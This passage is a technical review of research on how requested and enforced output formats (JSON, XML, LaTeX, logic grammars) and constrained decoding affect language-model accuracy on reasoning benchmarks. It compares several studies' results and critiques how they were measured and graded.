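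With scratchpads on, most format effects were close to zero, but for some models these small effects are harder to interpret. OLMo 3 7B's ZebraLogic score without a required format fell from 69.3% to 51.7% when it used its scratchpad, possibly because it ran out of tokens. Requiring a format then changed the score by only about −1 point, which left it well below 69.3%.

The results for writing were different, with requests for LaTeX lowering quality scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points in five models. The grading model gave similar scores after the researchers removed the LaTeX commands, so the markup alone didn't explain the drop. Two-step formatting recovered some of the quality for most models, but scratchpads did not.

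### Commercial models and the XML collapse

When Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it, three of the four commercial models improved on average over the three reasoning tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 each. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. A request for structure therefore doesn't always lower scores, but four models from three companies are too few to establish a general rule. The reason for the difference is unknown because the companies don't publish how they trained these models.

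Masking didn't hurt Claude or Grok either, although their services could enforce only JSON. GPT-5.4 nano is the exception. On MATH-500, it gained 2.2 points when the decoder enforced JSON, but lost 28.7 with enforced LaTeX and 59.4 with enforced XML. It lost only 2.7 points when XML was requested but not enforced.

Under enforced XML, the model put placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field instead of doing the calculation, and its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. With the same prompt and enforced XML, GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI probably trained the newer model for structured output in JSON, and that the training didn't carry over to other grammars.

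On average across six open models, the request causes most of the loss. But this case shows that for a particular model and grammar, the decoder can cause nearly all of a very large loss.

### A proof that masking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a mathematical proof that masking does no harm under certain conditions. It takes one line. Let the correct answer be a particular sequence of tokens, all of which the grammar allows. Then

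P_masked(correct answer) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … ) ≥ P(correct answer)

because each Z is at most 1, and dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't make a probability smaller. If the mask blocks a token that the model might have written somewhere along that sequence, the probability of the correct answer rises.

The same formula produced the bias in the baker example, and the two results are compatible. If every valid reply that starts with 5 is the correct "54", masking raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.09 to 0.10, while grammar-aligned decoding would raise it to 0.91. Masking did not lower the chance of a correct answer, but it gave most of the probability to wrong answers.

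The first premise is that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, with the mask applied only to the final answer after the model has finished reasoning. This holds for two-step formatting, but not for a JSON record with a reasoning field, where the mask is active from the first brace. Nguyen and colleagues treat the second case separately and conclude that a constraint's effect on accuracy is indeterminate if it allows some good lines of reasoning and excludes others.

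The proof also assumes that the grammar allows the correct answer. This assumption fails if the answer is 2.5 and the field accepts only whole numbers. Nguyen and colleagues' test with film reviews shows a milder version of the problem. Four models had to label each review "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words changed almost nothing, since the models were already using them. When the mask allowed only substitutes, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

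The last premise is in a footnote: an answer that is correct in meaning but can't be extracted in the required form counts as wrong. The proof depends heavily on this. Suppose a schema requires digits, and the model answers the baker question as follows:

| Reply | Right? | Valid? | Probability | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fifty-four | yes | no | 0.5 | 0 |
| 54 | yes | yes | 0.2 | 0.4 |
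| 84 | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The mask blocks "fifty" as the first token and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5, so the model is right 40% of the time. A strict grader that accepts only "54" would have given the unmasked model 20%, so masking looks like a gain of 20 points. A lenient grader that also accepts the answer in words would have given the same model, with the same probabilities, 70%, so masking looks like a loss of 30 points.

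The effect of masking also depends on where the invalid token appears. If the model had written "54 rolls" instead of "fifty-four", the mask would have allowed 54 and then blocked "rolls". All of the 0.7 would have gone to the correct number, and masking would not have lowered the score even under lenient grading. Masking is therefore safer when the model has already chosen an answer and only the surrounding punctuation or wording is wrong.

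The premises reduce to one condition, which is that the mask removes only replies the grader would have marked wrong anyway. Every other reply then becomes at least as probable as before, so accuracy can't fall. The reasoning doesn't need to be held fixed, because the same inequality applies to the complete reply, including the reasoning. The condition also works for software that always picks the most probable token. If the reply it produces without the mask is valid, the mask doesn't change it.

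If a strict grader rejects every output the mask would block, its scores can show that masking makes answers usable. They can't show whether masking makes a model reason worse, because the grader would have marked any correct answers lost to masking as wrong anyway.

### What the experiments add to the proof

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models from four families on GSM8K, the Last Letter task, a harder eight-name version of it, and the 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. An eleventh model did the rewriting in two-step formatting. They also tried a method in which the model reasons freely until it reaches the end of its text, then writes a masked JSON answer in the same run.

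On GSM8K, enforcing JSON produced some very large gains. The table also shows accuracy without masking divided by the share of replies that the program could read, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | JSON requested | Readable replies | Accuracy among readable replies | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1% | 58.7% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.7% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
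| Qwen3 4B | 85.3% | 96.7% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.6% | 28.5% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | – | 86.7% |

For the first three models, enforcing the format raised the score almost exactly to the accuracy of the replies that were already readable. The gain therefore seems to come almost entirely from making more replies readable rather than from better arithmetic.

Nguyen and colleagues describe two common reasons for unreadable JSON. Some models wrote an explanation before the record, and others wrapped a correct record in a Markdown code fence. They concede that counting these replies as failures may seem harsh, since a program could extract the answers, but argue that the replies don't follow the requested format. Their argument holds for a developer with a strict parser, but the unmasked scores are much too low as a measure of arithmetic.

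#### Masks that carry information about the answer

The masks in that table enforced JSON and also required a non-negative whole number. Nguyen and colleagues call this kind of extra rule a validity constraint, and they measured its effect separately on the Last Letter task, where the mask required exactly four letters.

When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer, enforcing the JSON did not change its score of 53.6%. Enforcing the four-letter rule raised the score to 71.0%. In one example, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and with the rule in force it answered "oyaa".

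Fixing the number of names is useful in a product, because that number is known in advance. In a test of ability, however, the mask reveals the length of the answer, which the model would otherwise have to get right by itself, so a score with this rule isn't comparable to one from free generation. The 17.4-point gain is evidence that a mask can correct slips, but it isn't evidence that enforcing a format alone corrects them.

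Nguyen and colleagues also forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally helped on GSM8K and AIME, but Qwen3.5 4B lost 6.6 points on AIME. The proof doesn't cover this kind of rule, because the rule excludes replies that a strict grader would have accepted.

#### Reasoning inside the record

Llama 3 8B scored lower when it reasoned inside JSON than when it reasoned first, even though the decoder enforced the format in both cases. On GSM8K, it scored 71.8% with its reasoning in a JSON field and 77.8% when it reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer. On Last Letter, the scores were 2.0% and 71.0%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt, as do Lee and colleagues.

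The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues doesn't fully isolate the effect of the prompt, because the mask applied to the reasoning in one condition and only to the answer in the other. But masking doesn't make the 2.0% score unavoidable, since the same model scored 78% on Last Letter in Castillo's replication with an enforced schema, a reasoning field and three solved examples. Nguyen and colleagues gave no examples in this test, so the instructions are a more likely cause than the decoder.

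### A report that blames the decoder

A chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book that the researcher Luv Verma published in August 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion. Its title is "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Verma gave three open models GSM8K questions with no format, with a request for JSON, and with the JSON enforced:

| | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
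|---|---|---|---|
| No format | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| JSON requested | 95.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| JSON enforced | 93.9% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Effect of the request (points) | +4.2 | +5.7 | −3.4 |
| Further effect of the decoder (points) | −1.2 | −4.4 | −25.3 |

The test used 200 questions and five random seeds, with scratchpads turned off after they had spoiled the first run. The chapter describes gpt-oss-20b's score with the format enforced as noisy, and in other experiments in the book the scoring program couldn't read that model's output format. Enforcement lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 1.2 points, or two or three questions, but the score was still higher than without a format. The evidence that the decoder causes the loss therefore comes mainly from Llama 3.1 8B.

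Its loss is too large to dismiss as chance, but the same model showed no such loss in *JSONSchemaBench*, discussed in the previous section. When the prompt asked for JSON, the model scored almost the same there as in Verma's test. All four programs for constrained decoding then raised its score slightly, whereas Verma's enforcement lowered it by 25 points. Masking alone can't explain this difference, so something about the grammar, the prompt or the scoring in Verma's test must have contributed.

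Masking never makes a valid reply less probable, so it can lower a score only by removing invalid replies that would have earned credit. If the requested and enforced conditions had the same prompt, length limit and scoring rule, at least a quarter of Llama's replies to the plain request must have broken the grammar and still counted as correct, apart from sampling error. If nearly all of a model's replies already fit the grammar, masking could barely lower its score. This conflicts with the chapter's suggestion that enforcement may not be worth the drop in score when a model already produces valid JSON reliably.

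A correct reply could have broken the grammar in several ways. Llama may have written its working in prose and put the JSON at the end, as some models did in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Enforcement would have made it start with a brace, and if the schema had no reasoning field, Llama would have had nowhere to write its working. Or the schema may have put the answer field first. Llama could still have reasoned first when it was only asked for the format, but enforcement would have made it answer first. The chapter doesn't print the prompts or the schema, and Verma didn't release the code or the raw replies, so nobody can check which happened.

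Scoring is another possible cause of the loss. Earlier in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of Qwen3 8B's GSM8K replies and got scores from 54.6% to 90.4%. If the requested and enforced replies were scored by different rules, or the enforced record contained another number after the answer, an extraction error could have been mistaken for an effect of the decoder. A scoring rule that missed some correct answers in prose would also explain why two models appeared to improve when Verma asked for JSON.

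Differences in task probably explain part of the disagreement over whether the request itself causes a loss. GSM8K problems need only a few steps of arithmetic, and Castillo also found little or no loss on them. Lee and colleagues measured their losses on competition mathematics, graduate science and logic puzzles, where a model has more reasoning to shorten.

The three studies' results for Qwen3 8B, the only model they all tested, differ mostly in the scores without enforcement. Turning on the mask lowered its JSON score by 6.5 points in Lee and colleagues' MATH-500 test, raised it by 34.2 in Nguyen and colleagues' GSM8K test, and lowered it by 1.2 in Verma's GSM8K test. The two GSM8K scores were 3 points apart when JSON was enforced (90.9% and 93.9%) but 38.4 points apart when it was only requested (56.7% and 95.1%). Most of the 38.4-point gap comes from replies that Nguyen and colleagues'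 program couldn't read, so it is weak evidence of how the decoder affects reasoning.

An experimenter could avoid this ambiguity by saving the replies to the plain request and sorting them by whether they are right and whether the grammar would have allowed them. The share that is right but not allowed is the largest loss of accuracy that masking could cause. For Llama 3.1 8B, those replies would also show whether the decoder had removed the written reasoning, reversed the order of the fields or merely rejected a code fence.

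## Which models and tasks lose or gain from structure

GPT-4o solved 17.0% of a set of hard competition problems when the prompt asked for a JSON record with only an answer field. When the record also had a field for reasoning, it solved 58.7%, slightly more than the 56.3% it solved in ordinary prose. The likely cause of the gap between the two JSON results is that the answer-only record left no place for working. Fan, who reports these figures, argues that a format does harm when a model has little capacity to spare, but capacity can't explain this gap because the model and the problems were the same each time.

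### What a model can compute without writing any working

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model restricted to a finite set of possible outputs can solve only a limited class of problems. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so a calculation that needs many sequential steps may need more layers than the model has.

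The limited class, called TC0, contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input gets. Each gate in the circuit checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are on. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such circuits can still multiply two long numbers.

The proof starts from an earlier result that a circuit of some fixed depth C can reproduce the computation behind a single token. If a grammar allows only finitely many outputs, one of them is the longest, with N tokens. Masking adds only a fixed operation at each token, so a circuit of depth

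N × C

can reproduce the whole reply. Neither number grows with the question, so the problem is in TC0.

Deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links is probably outside TC0. It is among the hardest problems in the class NL, which most theorists believe is larger than TC0. If they are right, no model that must immediately reply "yes" or "no" can answer correctly for networks of every size.

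Writing out the reasoning removes the limit because each token becomes input for the next, so a model can take more steps by writing more text. Banerjee and colleagues use a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that, for any program on a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer), some language model can carry out t steps by writing about t tokens. A grammar that allows reasoning before the answer preserves this ability.

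The theorem assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers, that its arithmetic precision grows only logarithmically with input length, and that it always gives the same reply to the same input. It also assumes that the model writes nothing before the constrained output, so it doesn't cover models with a hidden scratchpad. It also doesn't cover JSON records with a free text field, because the field can hold text of any length and there is no longest reply N. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a weaker limit applies to grammars with infinitely many outputs. Their positive result shows only what specially constructed models could do, and a trained model may use the same space badly.

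The limit comes from the short reply, so a model that chose to answer in one word would face it even without a mask. The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it can't be used to estimate how many points a model will lose on a real test. The baker question from the first section needs only two operations, which a circuit of fixed depth could do. A model that gets it wrong without writing out its working has probably never learned to do both in one pass.

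An experiment in the same paper separates working from enforcement. Nine open models solved problems from GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with variables in place of numbers, so each answer is a formula. These are the models' average scores, calculated from the paper's results:

| | Grammar not enforced | Grammar enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Formula only | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| Reasoning, then formula | 31.6% | 36.7% |

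Enforcing the grammar raised the average score by about 1 point when models gave no reasoning, while removing the reasoning from unenforced replies lowered it by nearly 5. Comparing only free reasoning (31.6%) with an enforced formula (28.3%) would have made the loss look like an effect of enforcement. The individual models' scores are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 questions, so the differences for single models are rough.

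### Reasoning first and enforcing later

The 36.7% in the table is the score of CRANE, the method the paper is named after. The prompt tells the model to put formulas between double angle brackets. Software lets the model write freely until it opens the brackets, enforces the grammar until the brackets close, and then lets the model write freely again. CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than free reasoning.

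Some of that gain came from an increase in formulas that the grader could parse. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the share of valid formulas rose from 82% to 94% and accuracy from 29% to 38%. The mask also allowed only variables that occur in the problem, so it prevented the model from inventing variables as well as from writing invalid syntax. The gain therefore isn't evidence that enforcing a notation improves reasoning.

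Unlike CRANE, the In-Writing method from the previous section doesn't need the model to write the brackets. In this method, from *Thinking Before Constraining* by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), the model reasons until it is about to end its reply. The software then intercepts the end-of-text token and starts a masked JSON record instead, which adds 5 to 20 tokens. An earlier version also switched to JSON whenever the model wrote an opening brace. On GSM8K this often cut the reasoning short, and accuracy fell by more than 30%.

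The paper reports gains of up to 27% over natural generation, but the reasoning text was the same in both conditions, so the whole difference comes from how the answer was extracted. On Shuffled Objects, Llama 3 8B scored 1.0% when the answer was extracted from its prose with a search pattern and 39.2% with In-Writing. In the paper's example, the model concludes that Bob is dancing with "Helga!" but never gives the letter. The mask then makes it write "A", which is Helga's letter. The free-generation baseline was far too low because the search pattern missed answers like this one.

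The paper's "constrained" scores for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K (48.9%) and Last Letter (28%) are the same as those Tam and colleagues obtained by asking for JSON without enforcing it, so they are not evidence about masking. The paper also reports an advantage of up to 32% over CRANE, but Nguyen and colleagues graded formulas by hand, while Banerjee and colleagues computed CRANE's scores with a theorem prover. The hand graders also rejected some of the reference answers as faulty. These differences in grading could account for part of the gap.

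#### Drafting before the record

Draft-conditioned decoding is a form of two-step formatting with an enforced second step. A model first writes a free draft, and then the same model or another one writes the record with the draft in its prompt and the mask turned on. Reddy, Walker and colleagues tested this method in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) on six open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of replies that were both correct and valid rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5% with draft-conditioned decoding. On GSM8K, the smallest model's score rose from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest model's from 86.4% to 95.2%.

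Their explanation uses Z from the previous section, the probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens. A model that would normally reply in prose gives an opening brace very little probability. Forcing the brace makes the model continue a text it would rarely have written, and its answer may be worse as a result. When the prompt already contains a finished draft, a brace is a natural next token and Z is close to 1.

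The draft also contains the solution, however, and that alone could produce the gain. Separating the two explanations would require a draft that makes JSON likely but doesn't help solve the problem. Extra attempts did not make up for the lack of a draft. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 13 masked replies scored about 73% on average, while a single draft followed by a masked record scored about 78%.

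Reddy and colleagues also separate the request from the decoder on MATH-500, and blame the decoder. This table gives averages over their six models, under two ways of scoring:

| | Every correct answer counts | Only valid records count |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 51.8% | – |
| JSON requested | 48.7% | 27.6% |
| JSON enforced | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Free draft, then JSON enforced | – | 41.9% |

In the first column, requesting JSON lowers the score by 3 points, and enforcing it lowers the score by another 20. That is far more than the 4.3-point drop that Lee and colleagues measured for enforced JSON on the same benchmark. In the second column, enforcement adds about 1 point, assuming that the two JSON-requested scores, which appear in separate parts of the paper, come from the same prompt. On that assumption, about 21% of the replies to the request were correct but invalid, and enforcement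 eliminated them but produced few correct records in their place.

Those replies may have contained reasoning that the record had no field for. The paper's example of the method uses a record with only an answer field, whereas every format in Lee and colleagues' reasoning tests had a place for reasoning. The missing field is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the largest model scored 86.4% on GSM8K under the mask, which would be hard without any reasoning. Even with a draft, the average score on MATH-500 was 10 points lower than with the plain prompt, so reasoning first recovered only a little over half of the loss.

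### Spare capacity

Fan gave four commercial models 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, asking for JSON without enforcing it. The schemas ranged from a single answer field to the 1,774-character version described in the first section. Most of the scores are averages over three runs:

| Model | Ordinary prose | Answer field only | One reasoning field | List of steps | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
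| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

When the JSON had one reasoning field, no model lost as much as a point, so JSON itself did not noticeably lower scores, even for GPT-4o mini. With the full schema, three of the four models lost between 14 and 31 points. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four, the full schema changed scores by at most 4 points in either direction.

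According to Fan, brackets, quotation marks and required fields compete with the mathematics for a model's limited capacity. Strong models can handle both, but a model near its limit drops part of the reasoning. The long instructions explain only some of the loss. In the main experiment, Haiku scored 88.7% with a short prompt. With a long prompt, it scored 80.7% when it had to write the analysis in prose and 52.5% when it had to write the same analysis in JSON.

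Most of Haiku's remaining loss came from the 2,048-token limit on replies, which 49% of its JSON replies reached. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased its score from 52.5% to 84.0%, less than 5 points below its prose score. On problems that both Claude models solved in prose, Haiku's median reply had 665 tokens and Sonnet's had 94, so Haiku reaches the limit sooner when the schema adds more text.

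GPT-4o mini's results are better evidence for Fan's explanation. None of its replies reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. It also wrote slightly more in JSON than in prose, about 850 tokens against 750, though some of the JSON tokens were field names and repeated information. In the main experiment it lost 28 points, 19 of which the long prose prompt didn't reproduce. The full schema differs from the lighter ones in length, number of fields and nesting, so it's unclear which of these differences caused the loss.

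The evidence that format doesn't affect strong models is weaker. When Fan later repeated the full-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes this to a change in how the company was running the model, because Sonnet's scores in prose and with lighter schemas stayed the same. Whatever the cause, only the full-schema score fell, so this is still a format effect of about 30 points. A developer can't rely on a strong model to handle a long schema if its performance can drop like this.

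Accuracy in prose doesn't identify the vulnerable models well either. Sonnet and Haiku had nearly the same accuracy in the main experiment (89.3% and 88.7%) but very different losses. Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 AIME problems, where its accuracy fell from 96.2% in prose to 91.0% in JSON. The drop isn't statistically significant, but it casts some doubt on Fan's rule of thumb that structured output is safe when a model scores above 90% without it.

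A regression over four models and four hard benchmarks supports the general pattern. Fan estimated each model's capacity from its prose scores on the other benchmarks, to keep the score being explained out of the estimate. JSON lowered scores more where capacity was lower (p = 0.004). However, the 16 combinations come from only four models, which also differ in company and training.

### Small models and valid wrong answers

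If spare capacity matters, the smallest models should suffer most. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal device, on 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, letter strings, object tracking, logic and tool use. The baseline was a prompt that asked for JSON, so the comparison measures what enforcement adds to a request:

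| | JSON requested | Answer-only JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid record | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Valid record with the correct answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid record with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A developer who monitored only whether records were valid would see an improvement from 61.5% to 100%, even though the share of useful records hardly changed. Bad replies also became harder to notice, because software rejects a broken record but accepts a well-formed one with the wrong number in it.

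The enforced record had no reasoning field, so these models also lost space to reason. In a smaller study with four models, accuracy was 26.8% with an enforced answer-only record, 31.5% when the prompt asked for JSON without enforcement, and 36.5% with an enforced record that included a short rationale. Even at this size, enforcement can accompany a gain in accuracy if the record has space for reasoning.

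Size didn't predict the losses in any simple way. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 11.9 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 20.0 for the 1.5-billion version and 15.3 for the 3-billion version, which Ray tested separately. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 improved, because it had done poorly when it was only asked for JSON. Ray's measure records any gain as a tax of zero, but the averages imply that SmolLM2 gained about 6 points.

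#### A meeting that lasts three hours

In Ray's most striking test, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. Accuracy was 91.5% when JSON was requested and 48.0% when the same record structure was enforced, though every entry was valid in both conditions. Asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model produced an entry that a calendar program would have accepted, with every detail correct except the duration, which was 180 minutes.

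Something besides masking must have contributed to this, since masking shouldn't change entries that already fit the grammar. The grammar may have been stricter than the validity check, for instance by allowing only one field order or one kind of spacing, or the prompt or software may also have differed between the conditions. All 104 wrong entries had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other mistake, which points to a specific fault. A general shortage of capacity would more likely have produced errors in dates, names and times as well.

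The test still shows that a valid entry can be wrong, so a developer who turns on enforcement should recheck the records' contents. It is weak evidence that small models cannot reason and write JSON together, because Qwen2.5 1.5B did both in 91.5% of cases without enforcement.

### Correct answers that score zero

Strict format requirements can give a capable model a very low score. Galeone and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 0% on GSM8K with a plain prompt, although it got 84.3% of the problems right. A reply counted only if it was both correct and a valid JSON record, and the plain prompt never mentioned JSON. The zero therefore measures how often GPT-4o writes the required record without being asked, not its ability to do arithmetic or follow instructions.

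When the prompt did ask for JSON, GPT-4o again scored 0%, this time because it put every record inside a Markdown code fence, which the parser rejected. A more lenient parser found the correct answer in 95.7% of the replies. This second zero does reflect the model's formatting habits, but an instruction not to use fences, or a line of code to strip them, would fix it. The company's prompt-writing tool found such an instruction, and the strict score rose to 95.2%.

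Under lenient scoring, the score rose from 84.3% with the plain prompt to 95.7% with the JSON prompt. This 11.4-point gain probably comes from the added instructions rather than the format, because only the JSON prompt told the model that it was a maths expert and should solve the problem step by step.

The subject of a test can also cause format errors. Mathematicians usually write formulas in LaTeX, which uses many backslashes, and JSON treats a backslash as the start of a special character. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote LaTeX inside JSON records on the MATH benchmark, fewer than half of the records were valid, and its strict score was 8.5%. The score reached about 39% when the tool's revised prompt asked for plain notation, such as `sqrt(5)`, although the model was no better at mathematics. School arithmetic rarely needs LaTeX, so the same model with the same schema can lose far more points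 to broken syntax on advanced problems.

### Translating sentences into logic

Structure can help most when the notation is the hard part. In FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems written by experts, a model translates English sentences into first-order logic, a notation for statements such as "every dog is an animal". A program called Prover9 then works out what follows from the formulas, but it can't run if a bracket is missing.

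Banerjee and colleagues tested three models on 203 of these problems. The first figure in each cell is the share of correct translations, and the figure in brackets is the share that Prover9 could read:

| Model | Free reasoning, then formulas | Grammar enforced throughout | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0% (57.1%) | 39.4% (86.2%) | 46.3% (85.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.0% (70.9%) | 37.4% (87.7%) | 42.4% (87.7%) |
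| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 18.7% (54.2%) | 28.1% (76.9%) | 31.0% (75.9%) |

Enforcing the grammar raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points for two of the models and by one problem for the third. On GSM-Symbolic, the same kind of enforcement did worse on average than free reasoning. The results differ partly because logic has more syntax to get wrong, and partly because the logic grammar allowed comments, where the models could write out their reasoning. The gain in logic is therefore consistent with models needing room to reason.

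Llama's translations weren't always correct, even when Prover9 could read them. Among the readable ones, accuracy fell from 56% with free reasoning to 46% with the grammar enforced. Enforcement didn't necessarily make Llama's logic worse, because the readable translations now include those of problems on which it used to make syntax errors, and these problems may be harder.

Reddy and colleagues found an even sharper contrast on FOLIO. Their six models scored between 0% and 1% when a prompt described the notation, and between 14.8% and 23.2% when a mask enforced it. As with function calls, an answer in ordinary English would be useless here, so there is no free-generation score for comparison. The gain is relative to attempts at the same notation without the mask.

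### A null result in 43 of 48 cases

Fan cites a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The study used causal inference, a set of methods for separating the effect of one factor from others that vary with it. The result suggests that other differences between prompts explain some of the effects reported elsewhere. Fan considers it consistent with the small effects on GSM8K.

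The weight of the 43 null results as evidence depends on how small an effect each scenario could have detected. Fan's summary doesn't name the models or give the number of questions. Fan's own tests show that a moderate effect is easy to miss. Opus scored 5.3 points lower on AIME in JSON than in prose, solving 10 problems only in prose and 3 only in JSON, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). A test would need about 270 such problems, twice as many as Fan used, to detect a loss of that size 80% of the time.

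Some of the effects in the other five scenarios may be due to chance. If each scenario was tested separately at the usual 5% threshold, two or three of the 48 would be expected to show an effect by chance, and five is not far above that. The study gives good reason to doubt that formats matter everywhere, but it doesn't rule out large losses in the conditions where other experiments found them, such as a long schema on hard mathematics or a record with no room for intermediate steps.

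### Where the explanations compete

Explanations based on room to reason, model capacity and task type often predict the same result, because a weak model on a hard problem also tends to need more intermediate steps. Only some results can therefore distinguish between these explanations.

Neither GPT-4o mini nor Sonnet lost a full point on hard mathematics when answering in a record with one reasoning field. If model capacity determined the loss, GPT-4o mini should have lost more than Sonnet, even with this light schema. Losses can be much larger when the format leaves no room to reason before answering. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call, with no text before the arguments, its score on the same problems fell from 60% to 10%. When the model was free to decide whether to use the function, it usually didn't, and scored 57%.

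Room for reasoning doesn't by itself explain why the answer-only schema sharply lowered GPT-4o's score but left the others nearly unchanged. Nothing enforced the schema, so the other models may have written their working outside the record. The replies would show whether they did. Room for reasoning also doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini lost points with the full schema, which had several reasoning fields and plenty of tokens to spare. That result is the best evidence that model capacity has a separate effect.

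In Reddy and colleagues' MATH-500 test, whether small models lost more from structure depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the original score. Moving from a plain prompt to enforced JSON lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score by 18.6 points and the 14-billion-parameter model's by 28.4. But the smaller model started at only 24.6%, so it had fewer points to lose. As a share of their original scores, the two smallest models lost about 70% and the four larger ones lost 27% to 39%. Above 3 billion parameters, neither measure showed a clear trend with size.

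Whether a schema raises or lowers a score depends on both the task and the model. On MMLU-Pro, JSON with the same schema raised Haiku's score by 15 points in law and lowered it by 13 in physics, in a single run of 100 questions per subject. Fan suggests that the schema's separate steps encourage a model to assess each option in turn, which suits law, while physics needs one continuous calculation. Across the three MMLU-Pro subjects that Fan tested, Haiku gained 2.3 points and GPT-4o mini lost 19.3.

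Most of these results can be explained if a model loses accuracy when it needs to write out more reasoning than the format allows. How much it needs to write depends on the model and on how many of the task's steps depend on one another, while the format and the token limit determine how much it can write before it must answer. This would explain why Haiku recovered with a higher limit and why GSM8K, which has few steps, usually shows little effect as long as the schema has a place for reasoning. Structure can also improve validity, as in FOLIO, and this gain can outweigh a loss.

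A direct test would separately vary the number of reasoning steps, the model's size and whether the format includes a reasoning field. Last Letter suits this test because each extra name adds one step. An experimenter could give several sizes of one model family lists of two, four and eight names, with and without a reasoning field, and count every correct answer regardless of syntax. If the loss comes from a lack of room to reason, it should grow with the number of names only when the reasoning field is missing. If writing JSON uses up capacity, the smaller models should also lose more on the longer lists when the field is present.
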